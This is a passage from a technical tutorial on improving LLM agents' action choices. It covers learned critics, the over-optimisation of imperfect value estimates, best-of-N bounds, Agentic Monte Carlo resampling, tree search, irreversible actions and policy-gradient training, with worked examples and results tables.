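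Zhai and colleagues' results are the best evidence here on transfer between agents. Their critic learned from Phi-3-mini, the weakest of the four agents, and helped all of them. In WebShop, the agents scored between 0.30 and 0.58 without the critic and between 0.60 and 0.64 with it, so it made little difference which model proposed the actions once the critic chose among them. GPT-4-turbo gained only 0.06. The researchers think the other agents gained less than Phi-3-mini because they reach states and propose actions that are rare in the critic's training data. The critic may also have undervalued actions that only a more capable agent could follow up. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it did not measure how the agents' true action values differ. The tree search that produced the training labels also favoured the better branches, so the labels describe an agent somewhat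 more capable than Phi-3-mini acting alone.

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 on HotPotQA with a critic trained on its own episodes and 0.44 with a critic trained on Phi-3-mini's. This difference of two questions in a hundred is too small to show that training the critic on another agent's episodes lowered the score. However, HotPotQA episodes last at most seven steps, which leaves the two agents little room to diverge after any one action.

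## Errors in the value estimate and how much weight to give it

Every critic makes errors, and an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will tend to take one that the critic overrates. Suppose five candidate actions have the same true value, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will exceed the true value by 0.12 on average. With 15 candidates, the average excess is 0.17.

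If the actions are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score does no harm. The inflated score does harm when a critic is trained on it. Q-learning includes the highest score in the next state in its training target, so the excess spreads to every action that leads to that state.

For a single choice, only differences between errors matter. Write each score as the true value plus an error e. If action b is best but the agent takes c, then c must have scored at least as high as b, and so

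regret = Q(b) − Q(c) ≤ e(c) − e(b)

*CriticJEPA* (2026), which scores a simulated robot's candidate movements by predicting where they lead, uses the same argument to bound the loss by the range of the errors across the candidates.

### When a larger candidate set does harm

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, argue that noise alone can make a wider search counterproductive. In their model, one candidate is right and n − 1 are wrong, the right one is better by Δ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. The best wrong candidate's score gets a bonus of roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)), which exceeds Δ once n is larger than

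1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ equals σ, the formula implies that the critic is already unreliable with three candidates. It may still be useful beyond that point. In this model, the pool always contains exactly one right candidate, so a random draw also gets worse as the pool grows. Selecting with the critic always beats a random draw because the right candidate still has a better chance of winning than any other.

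In their experiments, three open models of about 7 billion parameters answered exam questions step by step, while a search considered up to 16 candidates for each step and kept those with the highest scores. When the score was the model's own average log-likelihood, accuracy stayed level for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. When a trained reward model scored the steps, accuracy rose for all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Likelihood probably favours certain wrong steps consistently, and a larger pool of candidates contains more of them.

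In an agent, such lopsided errors most likely come from actions that are rare in the critic's training data, because training seldom corrects the critic's errors on them. Suppose the model at the sink proposes "heat mug" in 1% of its samples and "go to desk" in 59%. Heating the mug always leads to failure, but the critic gives it a value of 0.95. The critic's values for the other commands are exact, and the agent takes the highest-scoring command among N samples.

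| Candidates (N) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 65% | 71% | 48% | 29% |

Adding candidates helps at first because more lists include "clean mug". Beyond about ten, it does more harm than good because more lists also include "heat mug". With 100 candidates, 63% of lists include "heat mug", and the agent does slightly worse than the model alone.

### Coverage and the best-of-N bound

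Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off for a model that writes N responses and returns the one with the highest score from an imperfect reward model. The same mathematics applies to a single choice among commands. It uses two quantities:

C = Σ π*(a) × π*(a)/p(a)

ε² = Σ p(a) × (Q̂(a) − Q(a))²

Here p is the prior policy, π* is a good policy to compare with, and Q̂ is the critic's score. C measures *coverage*, or how often the prior proposes what the good policy would do. A low C means good coverage. If the good policy always takes one action, C is 1 divided by that action's probability under p. It is 3.3 for "clean mug" and would be 100 for an action that the model proposes 1% of the time. ε² is the critic's mean squared error over the model's own samples.

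For values between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, the expected regret is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²)

As N grows, the first term falls because the list is more likely to contain a good action, but the second term rises. An action with probability p appears in at most a fraction Np of the lists, so selection can multiply its probability by at most N. The mean squared error over the chosen actions can therefore be up to N times as large as over the samples. In the "heat mug" example, the critic is exact 99% of the time, so ε is only 0.095, but √(N ε²) is 0.30 for ten candidates and 0.95 for a hundred.

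Huang and colleagues also prove that, for a given C and ε, there are cases in which every method that works by sampling and scoring has a regret of at least ¼√(C ε²). More samples cannot remove this loss, because a critic can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about actions that the prior rarely proposes. When the good policy always takes a single action, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to this limit. But the right N depends on the critic's errors, which vary from state to state and are usually unknown.

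### The choice of α

The reweighting rule limits how far an overrated action can rise, regardless of the number of samples. In the "heat mug" example with unlimited samples, the rule gives a success rate of 68% at α = 0.25 and about 70% at α = 0.1, whereas always choosing the highest-scoring action would make the agent heat the mug every time.

Return to the original three commands, and suppose that the critic overrates "open drawer", whose true value is 0.05. An agent that follows the critic alone switches to the drawer as soon as its score passes the 0.80 of "clean mug". Under the reweighting rule, the drawer becomes the more likely choice only when its score exceeds

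0.80 + α log(0.30/0.10)

This is 0.91 at α = 0.1 and 1.07 at α = 0.25, but a success probability can't exceed 1. The table gives the agent's chance of success for three scores.

| Rule | Drawer scored 0.05 (correct) | Drawer scored 0.85 | Drawer scored 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| α = 0.1 | 80% | 53% | 35% |
| α = 0.25 | 71% | 54% | 49% |
| α = 1 | 42% | 39% | 39% |
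| Prior policy alone | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% |

A large α makes the critic's error nearly harmless, but it also leaves the model's own mistake uncorrected. At α = 1, the agent carries the dirty mug to the desk 46% of the time even when every score is correct. The best setting depends on how often the critic is badly wrong. If the critic sometimes scores the drawer at 0.95 and is otherwise exact, α = 0.25 works better than α = 0.1 only when the error occurs in more than about 38% of such situations.

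The prior protects the agent only against errors on actions that the language model rates as unlikely. If the critic overrates "go to desk", which the language model rates as twice as likely as "clean mug", the prior makes the mistake easier to trigger. At α = 0.25, "go to desk" overtakes "clean mug" once the critic scores it at 0.63, a smaller overestimate than would be needed if the agent followed the critic alone. Errors that the critic and the language model share are the hardest to correct by adjusting the weight between them.

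### Pessimistic estimates

Another remedy is to lower the least reliable scores. Suppose the true values of the candidates vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a common action, the critic's errors have the same standard deviation, so on average half of a score's distance from 0.70 is noise, and the best estimate for a score of 0.85 is 0.775. For a rare action, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, on average only a tenth of the distance reflects the action's true value, so the best estimate for a score of 0.90 is 0.72. The agent should therefore take the common action despite its lower score.

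Conservative Q-learning builds pessimism into the critic's training. For each recorded action a, it adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

κ × [log Σ exp Q̂(s, a′) − Q̂(s, a)]

The sum is over the actions available in the state, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the recorded action's score or lowering the scores of the other actions, so an action that never appears in the recordings cannot easily keep a high score.

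In Yan and colleagues' household tasks, when a critic trained on recordings chose from the language model's shortlist of commands, this penalty raised its success rate from 49% to 80%. When the critic had to consider every command, the penalty lowered its success rate from 27% to 3%.

A strong penalty can also bring back the problem that the critic was meant to solve. If f(a) is the share of recordings that take action a in a given state, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

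Q̂(a) = y(a) + κ × (1 − w(a)/f(a))

where y is the ordinary training target and w(a) is the action's share of Σ exp Q̂. As κ grows, w has to approach f, and the scores end up ranking actions by how common they are. Suppose that the recordings at the sink show the desk, the mug and the drawer in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, and that the targets are the true values. With κ = 5, the setting that Yan and colleagues used, "go to desk" gets a score of 0.59 and "clean mug" 0.13. The order is correct only when κ is below about 1. Their own critic did much better than a model that imitated the recordings (31%), so it evidently avoided the worst of this effect.

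Huang and colleagues apply pessimism when the agent chooses instead of when the critic learns. Their rule is

π(a) = p(a) × max(0, Q̂(a) − λ)/β

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight of an action grows in proportion to its score, whereas under the reweighting rule it grows exponentially. With "heat mug" on the list and β = 0.1, the agent heats the mug 5% of the time and succeeds 76% of the time. No choice of α in the reweighting rule gets above about 72%. The rule is the exact solution when the penalty on leaving the prior is the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in an unlikely action's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Huang and colleagues prove that it achieves the √(C ε²) limit, up to a constant, and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The exponential rule can miss that limit for every α.

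The practical gain was smaller and came mainly when the reward model was poor. Both rules were tested on the small open model Phi-3-Mini with 8,192 samples per problem. On grade-school mathematics, taking the top-scoring answer from the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unaided model, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, the gains were 13.1% and 12.4%, respectively. These figures use the best β for each case, which favors the pessimistic rule.

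### Over-optimisation in robots and software agents

A long list of candidates does not always lower success. In four simulated robot tasks in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), average success was highest with 32 candidates, the largest number tested. It was only marginally higher than with eight, however, and each decision took 3.5 times as long as with one candidate, compared with 1.5 times as long for eight.

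Errors in the value estimate depend on how the candidates are generated as well as how many there are. *CriticJEPA* measured how much more favourable its predictions were than the real outcomes. The average gap was 1.9 for recorded movements and 17.4 for movements produced by a search. A search that optimises the critic's score will find the critic's errors much faster than sampling from a policy will.

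In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to help MiniMax-M2.7, a much larger model, repair real software projects. The model alone solved 68.5% of 202 tasks. It solved 67.2% when the critic chose among candidate actions at every step, and 72.3% when the critic intervened only after giving the model's own proposal a very low score, which happened on 0.47% of steps.

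These differences are uncertain because the unaided model's results varied by about 3.5 points between runs and the researchers chose the threshold using the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash provides a cleaner test, since they did not tune the threshold separately for it. On the full set of 500 tasks, it improved from 72.6% to 74.3% with occasional intervention.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the critic did poorly at every step because its training examples were too easy. Those examples came from weak and strong models, with near-duplicates removed, whereas one model's candidates often differ only slightly. The researchers also tried to get more varied candidates by telling MiniMax-M2.7 that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asking for diverse ones, but its success rate on the 500 tasks fell from 75.5% to about 70%.

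*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) separated the critic's quality from the prior's coverage by keeping the source of candidates fixed. TMAX-9B, an open model that works through a computer's command line, solved 50.0% of tasks alone. With eight candidates per step, it solved 51.0% when it picked from the list itself and 54.8% when it compared the candidates in pairs. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, picked from the list, the success rate rose to 68.0%. TMAX-9B was therefore already proposing much better actions than it took, and its weakness as a critic was the main obstacle. Training it on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised its success rate as its own critic to 57.1%. Two-thirds of the remaining clear errors were about what a command does or whether it would run in the current environment.

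A strong critic also helps larger agents. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used two stronger models to choose actions for two open models on 89 command-line tasks.

| Agent | Alone | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

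The small drop for K2-Horizon is weak evidence of over-optimisation, because the share of attempts that ran out of time also rose, from 0.4% to 1.5%. Selection used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the agents alone. The critic was more capable than the agent in these tests. With a strong agent and a weaker critic, the result can reverse, as it did for one value function in TextCraft.

### Checking a critic before using it

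A developer can start by measuring how accurately the critic ranks held-out pairs of actions. The developer uses rollouts from the same state to estimate which action in each pair is better, then counts how often the critic's ranking matches. The pairs should come from the agent that will use the critic, since Zou and colleagues' experience suggests that a more varied set makes the test too easy. Weighting each mistake by the difference in value keeps near-ties from dominating the result.

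Accuracy on pairs overstates how often the critic will pick the best action from a longer list. After training, Kang and colleagues' critic agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 74.6% of pairs, but the two chose the same action out of eight only 57.8% of the time. Both figures measure agreement with a stronger model, which may itself be wrong. Ranking candidates well is also of limited use if the candidates are poor. In *CriticJEPA*, the ranking correlated better with real outcomes for movements retrieved from recordings (0.41) than for movements generated for the goal (0.28), but the generated movements led to better results.

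Calibration needs a separate check on the actions the agent selects. If the critic predicts 80% success for 100 selected actions and only 60 succeed, its scores are too high for the actions that matter, even if they are right on average over all candidates. Splitting the results by how common each action was in training can reveal the kind of error in the "heat mug" example.

Dalal and colleagues suggest looking at the margin between the two highest scores, which requires no labels. In one subject, 44% of the choices based on likelihood had a margin below 0.1, and in one of those choices, a wrong answer scored 0.009 higher than the right one. However, small margins can be harmless, because they also occur when two actions are equally good.

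The decisive test of a critic is the agent's return. Bhandari and colleagues prove that selection does at least as well as the original policy if the chosen actions have a non-negative average advantage in the states the new agent reaches. A critic can therefore help without being very accurate. If it picks either "clean mug" (advantage +0.495) or "open drawer" (−0.255), it breaks even by picking the mug 34% of the time. Testing the critic only on the old agent's episodes may not be enough, because it may meet unfamiliar situations once it starts to change the agent's behaviour.

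The developer should therefore run whole episodes with several values of α and several numbers of candidates, including the model alone and a random choice from the same candidates. If success rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows, while the predicted values keep rising, the agent is choosing actions that the critic overrates. Near a success rate of 70%, it takes about 1,000 episodes per setting to distinguish a gap of 4 percentage points from chance. The final comparison should use new tasks, because choosing the best of many settings overstates its success rate, just as choosing the highest of many scores overstates an action's value.

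## Selecting among whole trajectories with a value function

An agent program can run several courses of action for a while before choosing among them, because a critic can often judge them better once their consequences begin to show. The program then compares *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions, instead of single commands.

If action values were exact, an agent would not need to wait for whole trajectories before choosing, because each value would already account for everything that follows. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose step scores do not fully account for what follows. It proves that for any score that prefers one action to another, there is a deterministic task in which taking the highest-scoring action at each step earns nothing, while another route earns an arbitrarily large reward. Beam search of any fixed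 width can also fail, by discarding the best route after the first step. In some of these tasks, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route.

These are worst cases, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by following links through a graph of facts. Agents that ranked links by step scores often started with a wrong link that looked promising and rarely recovered. When they made the agents start with a correct link, agents with and without lookahead did about equally well.

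### Weighting copies of an episode

Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC) runs N copies of the same agent on a task and shifts its effort to the promising ones partway through. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, designed it for models that developers can reach only through an online service, so it needs neither the model's parameters nor its token probabilities. It applies the reweighting rule to a whole trajectory τ with return G(τ):

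π*(τ) ∝ p(τ) × exp(G(τ)/α)

Here p(τ) is the probability that the unmodified agent produces τ. Running the agent takes care of that factor, but the program has to estimate the other one before it knows the return. It uses the *soft value function*:

V(s) = log of the average of exp(G/α) over the unmodified agent's continuations from s

G counts the reward in s and all later rewards. The ordinary state value averages the returns themselves, whereas the soft value gives extra weight to the best continuations. Each copy starts with the same weight w, and after every step the program updates it:

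wₜ = wₜ₋₁ × exp(V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) + r(sₜ₋₁)/α)

The weight rises when the new state is more promising than the last. The final term keeps the credit for a reward that the agent has already collected, which V(sₜ) no longer includes. (Hwang and colleagues write β for α.)

At certain steps the program *resamples*. It draws N copies from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then resets the weights to be equal. Copies with high weights therefore tend to replace those with low weights. If V is exact, the distribution of the weighted copies approaches π* as N grows.

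Suppose three copies of the agent are at the sink and each has given a different command. With α = 0.25 and a return of 1 or 0, the soft value of a state with success probability q is log(1 + 53.6q). The state that all three copies started from has a soft value of 2.85.

| First command | Chance of success | Soft value | Share of the weight | Expected copies after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
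| go to desk | 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| clean mug | 0.80 | 3.78 | 0.81 | 2.44 |
| open drawer | 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Resampling raises the average copy's chance of success from 32% to 67% and the chance that at least one copy succeeds from 83% to 96%.

Hwang and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a 0-or-1 reward, resampling once with an exact value function never lowers the average copy's chance of success. But it can lower the chance that at least one copy succeeds. Suppose one of two copies is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. Without resampling, one copy always succeeds, but resampling at α = 1 draws the failing copy both times in 7% of cases.

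### Results of Agentic Monte Carlo

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned open Llama models with 8 and 11 billion parameters to read an unfinished episode and predict the rewards still to come. They ran the agent several times on each task, kept the episode with the highest return, and trained the models to predict the ordinary return of that episode. A version that estimated the soft value from three episodes did no better in ScienceWorld, scoring 0.332 compared with 0.347.

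The table gives average scores over three runs. A "prompted value" is the number that the same Llama model, without fine-tuning, wrote for each state.

| Environment and agent | One attempt | Best of 15 | Resampling, prompted values | AMC, trained values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.543 |
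| ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over one attempt came from making 15 attempts and keeping the best. For GPT-5.1 in WebShop, the value function added only another 0.024, which could be chance given standard errors of 0.013 and 0.009. The gain was largest for Llama in TextCraft, where the score nearly doubled.

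Trained values beat best of 15 in eight of the nine rows. Prompted values beat it in four, tied it in one and did worse in four. Similarly, Dong and colleagues' critic clearly helped only after fine-tuning on labelled verdicts.

The exception was GPT-5.1 in TextCraft, where resampling lowered the score by 0.099. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at the task that its episodes were short and similar. They suggest that this left little to improve and gave the value function little variety to learn from. The program then dropped copies that would have succeeded. Keeping only the best of eight episodes per training task probably made this worse, because a strong agent's best episodes include few failures. But the prompted values, which used no training data, also lowered the score. Part of the harm may therefore come from resampling itself, which can discard more good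 copies when the agent is strong.

The size of the gain for Llama in TextCraft is harder to explain. In one published example, the value function gave a score of 0.275 to a copy that later succeeded and 0.191 to one that later failed. At α = 1, the setting listed in the paper, the successful copy's weight would be only 9% larger, too little to favour it much. The researchers mention adjusting the temperature after training, so they may have used a smaller α.

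The timing of resampling affected the results. In WebShop, the program resampled once, after six of at most ten steps, which left time to complete a purchase. In ScienceWorld it resampled at steps 4 and 12 of 20, and in TextCraft at step 4 of 20. The researchers found these settings by trying several, and resampling four times in TextCraft did worse than once or twice. A standard rule that resamples whenever the weights become too uneven also did worse, scoring between 0.387 and 0.435 with five copies in WebShop, compared with 0.454 for the fixed step.

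A value function can also be trained on a cheaper agent's episodes. Hwang and colleagues trained one on Llama's episodes and used it with GPT-4.1-mini, where it kept between half and three-quarters of the gain over best of 15.

### Finding the best attempt

The score for multiple attempts is the score of the best attempt in each batch, identified using the environment's own reward. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, at least one of 15 independent attempts will succeed 79% of the time, but a user who can't tell which attempts succeeded and picks one at random will still get a success only 10% of the time.

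Some real tasks reveal whether the agent succeeded, whereas a shopper has no score for how well a product fits a request. For example, a program passes or fails its tests, and a crafted item is either in the inventory or not. When no reward is available, Hwang and colleagues suggest taking the copy with the largest weight, but their reported scores all rely on the reward.

They also averaged the five best of the 15 attempts for the Llama agents. This average rose from 0.202 to 0.371 in WebShop, from 0.183 to 0.226 in ScienceWorld and from 0.215 to 0.462 in TextCraft. The improvement was therefore not limited to a single lucky attempt, although identifying the best five also requires the reward.

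### Comparison with training on reward

Developers who have access to a model's parameters can train it on the reward instead. Hwang and colleagues compared AMC with GRPO, one such training method, in ScienceWorld, using Qwen2.5-3B as the agent for both. They trained their own GRPO models after finding that 30% of the test tasks had leaked into the training data of an earlier codebase.

| Method | Score | Training cost | Cost of running the test |
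|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one attempt | 0.182 | $395 | $5 |
| GRPO, best of 20 | 0.187 | $395 | $50 |
| AMC, 5 copies | 0.133 | $148 | $47 |
| AMC, 20 copies | 0.216 | $148 | $211 |

AMC outperformed the trained model only when it used many copies. AMC cost less in total for one run of the test, but would have cost more for two. Extra attempts hardly helped the GRPO model, so it had probably settled into repeating much the same behaviour.

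AMC scored 0.518 with GPT-5.1 as the agent and five copies, compared with 0.190 for a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B with five attempts. The gap reflects the stronger starting model more than the difference between the two methods.

### Tree search and the PUCT rule

Once AMC has dropped every copy that opened the drawer, it cannot go back to the drawer. A *tree search*, like the one Zhai and colleagues used to label their training pairs, keeps the states it has visited and can return to any of them.

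Many tree searches choose their path by a rule called PUCT, which takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return the search has found after taking the action, and p is the action's likelihood under the model. N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the likelihood draws the search towards plausible actions, and the visit count pushes it towards actions it has rarely tried.

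Suppose c is 1, N(s) starts at 1, untried actions have a Q of 0, and each try at the sink returns exactly the action's value. The first scores are then the likelihoods, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the search tries "go to desk" first. It tries "go to desk" again, but the low return of 0.10 and the growing visit count lower that action's score below that of "clean mug", which the search tries third. After 20 rounds, the search has tried "clean mug" 17 times and "go to desk" three times, and it has never tried "open drawer".

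The agent then uses the search results to choose an action. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, choose by number of visits, while Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, take the action with the highest Q. Either way the agent washes the mug, because the final choice depends on the returns, although the likelihood determined which actions the search explored first.

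The search can still overlook a good action for a long time if the model gives it a very low likelihood. If the model gave "clean mug" a probability of 1%, "go to desk" 89% and "open drawer" 10%, the search would need about 250 rounds before it tried "clean mug". The older UCT rule, which guided Zhai and colleagues' search, ignores likelihoods and tries every listed action once before repeating any. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) allows p to be the probability of the command's whole string, in which case a long or unusual phrasing would delay the first time the search tries an action.

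Shi and colleagues reduce this risk by flattening the likelihoods, with a temperature that would turn 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on text adventures such as *Zork I*, where opening a trapdoor can earn a large immediate reward and then lead to the player's death. When a simulated game ends in failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the program adds the note to the prompt, so the likelihoods in later rounds also reflect what the search has found.

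Untried actions need a sensible starting value. Liu and colleagues searched over the next tokens of a text and found that starting the value (Q) of each untried token at zero could stop exploration when other values were large, so they started it at the estimated value of the current text. Their search raised the share of continuations with the requested sentiment by 26 to 34 percentage points over sampling from the same model. Picking the best of 50 samples with the same value model helped little or not at all.

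### Language Agent Tree Search

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of search to agents that act in an environment. Its method, LATS, uses the UCT rule, so the model's likelihoods affect the search mainly through which five actions it samples at each state. The program carries out each action, shows the model the result, and prompts it to score the progress. After a failed episode, the model writes a note for later attempts.

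The starting value of a state is a weighted average of the model's score and a second score that is higher for actions the model sampled more often. The second score reintroduces action likelihood as if it were value, so at the sink it would favour "go to desk". Real returns gradually outweigh both scores as the search visits a state more often. *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025) observes that the evaluator's scores can be noisy and inconsistent, which limits how far ahead the search can plan.

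In WebShop, GPT-3.5 averaged 53.8 out of 100 with a single ReAct episode, 59.1 with the best of 30 and 75.9 with LATS, which also used 30 episodes. The share of fully matching purchases rose less, from 28% to 38%, and the test had only 50 requests. On HotPotQA, GPT-3.5 answered 32% of questions correctly with one episode, 38% with the best of 50 and 63% with LATS. These scores also depend on feedback from the environment about whether each answer was right, which an ordinary user could not give. But the best of 250 separate episodes reached only 42% with the same feedback, so the search did more than add attempts. Without the model's own score, LATS fell to 37%.

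The programming results don't have this problem. On HumanEval, the model wrote its own tests, used them to guide the search, and submitted one program to the real tests. GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of the problems this way, compared with 56.9% with ReAct.

### Sharing results between branches

A tree search can waste effort by treating the same choices made in a different order as unrelated. For example, a travel-planning agent may choose a flight and then a hotel on one branch, and the same hotel and then the same flight on another. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) records the average score of each group of choices wherever it occurs in the tree, and adds a bonus to actions that belong to high-scoring groups.

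The method was tested on DeepPlanning, a set of travel and shopping tasks in which a plan counts only if it meets every condition. One itinerary earned 93.8% partial credit but failed because it included the same attraction twice. The table gives the share of fully correct plans, averaged over the two kinds of task.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no search | 28.6% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
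| LATS | 38.8% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Tree search without shared results | 38.2% | 30.9% | 35.7% |
| HyperMCTS | 47.3% | 36.9% | 41.5% |

Search helped all three models, including a recent commercial one. The advantage of HyperMCTS over LATS is less certain, especially for Sonnet, because the researchers used the travel tasks themselves to choose each model's bonus size from five settings.

The search takes a lot of compute. With Qwen3.6-27B, HyperMCTS made about 122 model calls and generated 85,000 tokens per shopping task, and LATS generated 3.8 times as many tokens. Doubling the number of actions considered at each state from three to six raised accuracy by at most one percentage point for any of the four search methods compared.

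Sharing results can also misdirect the search when order matters. An agent succeeds if it washes the mug and then goes to the desk, but not if it leaves the mug on the desk and then washes something else. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their unordered groups can mix such cases.

### Returning to an earlier state

AMC has to duplicate a half-finished episode, and tree search has to return to an earlier state. Copying the episode's text restores what the model has read, but not the environment. Zhou and colleagues argue that copying the text is enough for many language tasks, and it is for a mathematical derivation. But if an agent has deleted a file, removing the command from the prompt does not bring the file back. Zhou and colleagues also list the need to revert to earlier states as a limitation of LATS.

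A program can restore the environment from a saved snapshot, or by restarting and repeating the earlier commands. Repetition works only if the environment responds the same way each time, and it gets slower as episodes get longer. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that best-of-N needs copies only of the starting environment, while tree search needs to return to states in the middle of an episode. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that if returning to a state means relaunching a tool from a saved file, the agent must either try fewer alternatives or use a lot of time and memory.

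Several systems now reduce the overhead of snapshots for software agents. *Planarian* (2026) saves and copies the agent's whole sandbox, and does much of this while the language model is still generating text. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's prompt together with the environment but keeps a memory of the abandoned attempt, so the agent can avoid repeating it. These systems cannot undo effects outside the sandbox, such as an email already received.

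### Actions that cannot be undone

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree search for websites, where some clicks can't be undone. The program explores safe actions before ones that look irreversible, such as pressing a submit button. After each action, it checks the browser's network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server. If it finds one, it discards all earlier states and makes the current page the root of a new tree. To return to an earlier page, it first repeats the steps that led there in a separate browser tab, and gives up if the page no longer matches its earlier state.

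With GPT-4o, this agent completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On a subset of 155 tasks, the researchers added its parts one at a time. An agent that considered several actions per step completed 54.8%, adding an ordinary tree search lowered this to 51.6%, and the full system reached 60.0%. These results are weak evidence because they differ from the first agent's by only five and eight tasks. Handling irreversible actions did not raise the rate by itself. Most of the increase from 51.6% to 60.0% came with a better rule for choosing which action to explore next.

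The network check confirms a permanent change only after it has happened. The earlier check, based on the button, is cautious, and only about 37% of the actions it flagged turned out to be permanent. Neither check shows whether a permanent action is a good one.

An agent can sometimes search among tentative choices before committing to one. In Xiao and colleagues' example, it can rearrange a shopping cart freely before it pays. When even the first steps are permanent, the agent needs a simulator or a *world model*, which predicts what each action would do. Klissarov and colleagues found that language models predict this unevenly. Even at the 65% accuracy they measured on web tasks, a model would get five predictions in a row right only 12% of the time if its errors were independent.

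*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a separate world model on the agent's experience and uses the language model only to guide the search. At the root of the tree, the PUCT rule uses an average of the language model's likelihoods and the world model's policy. Deeper in the tree, it uses only the world model's policy, because the predicted states there are lists of numbers that the language model cannot read. With Qwen2.5-3B, the agent reached high scores sooner than the same world model without a language model in two of four text adventures, and ended with higher scores in the other two. But the world model learns the consequences of actions from an agent that has taken them, so someone still has to provide a safe environment for practising irreversible ones.

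Because AMC reweights whole episodes, it also favours lucky ones. If a risky action happens to succeed in a simulator, AMC duplicates the copy that took it, and a tree search that tries each action only once stores the same lucky result. The action may then fail in the real environment.

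## Training the model so that its probabilities follow value

Training on reward changes how the language model itself ranks commands. The model acts, the environment scores the result, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters so that actions with better results become more likely. A critic or a tree search leaves the model's ranking unchanged and has to run whenever the agent acts. If the training succeeded completely, the agent could take the model's most likely command without a critic.

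### One step of the policy gradient

Most of this training follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average return fastest:

gradient = average over episodes of Σ A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over the actions in an episode, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that raises the log-probability of action a. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the other way.

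Suppose the agent at the sink has only two commands. "Go to desk" has a probability of 2/3 and an action value of 0.10, and "clean mug" has a probability of 1/3 and an action value of 0.80. The state value is 1/3, so the advantages are −0.23 and +0.47. The model computes the probabilities from one logit per command. The gradient of the log-probability of "clean mug" is 2/3 for its own logit and −2/3 for the other, where 2/3 is one minus the command's probability. If the agent tries "clean mug", an update with a step size of 1 raises its logit and lowers the other by 0.47 × 2/3 = 0.31, which increases the command's probability from 0.33 to 0.48. If the agent tries "go to desk" instead, the update also makes "clean mug" more likely, because "go to desk" has a negative advantage, but the probability of "clean mug" only rises to 0.37.

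The program has no access to the true advantage, but it can instead use the final return minus a *baseline*, a number representing the return the agent could have expected. With a baseline of 1/3, "clean mug" gets a credit of +0.67 when the episode succeeds and −0.33 when it fails. The action leads to success 80% of the time, so its credit averages +0.47, which is the advantage.

### One reward for a whole episode

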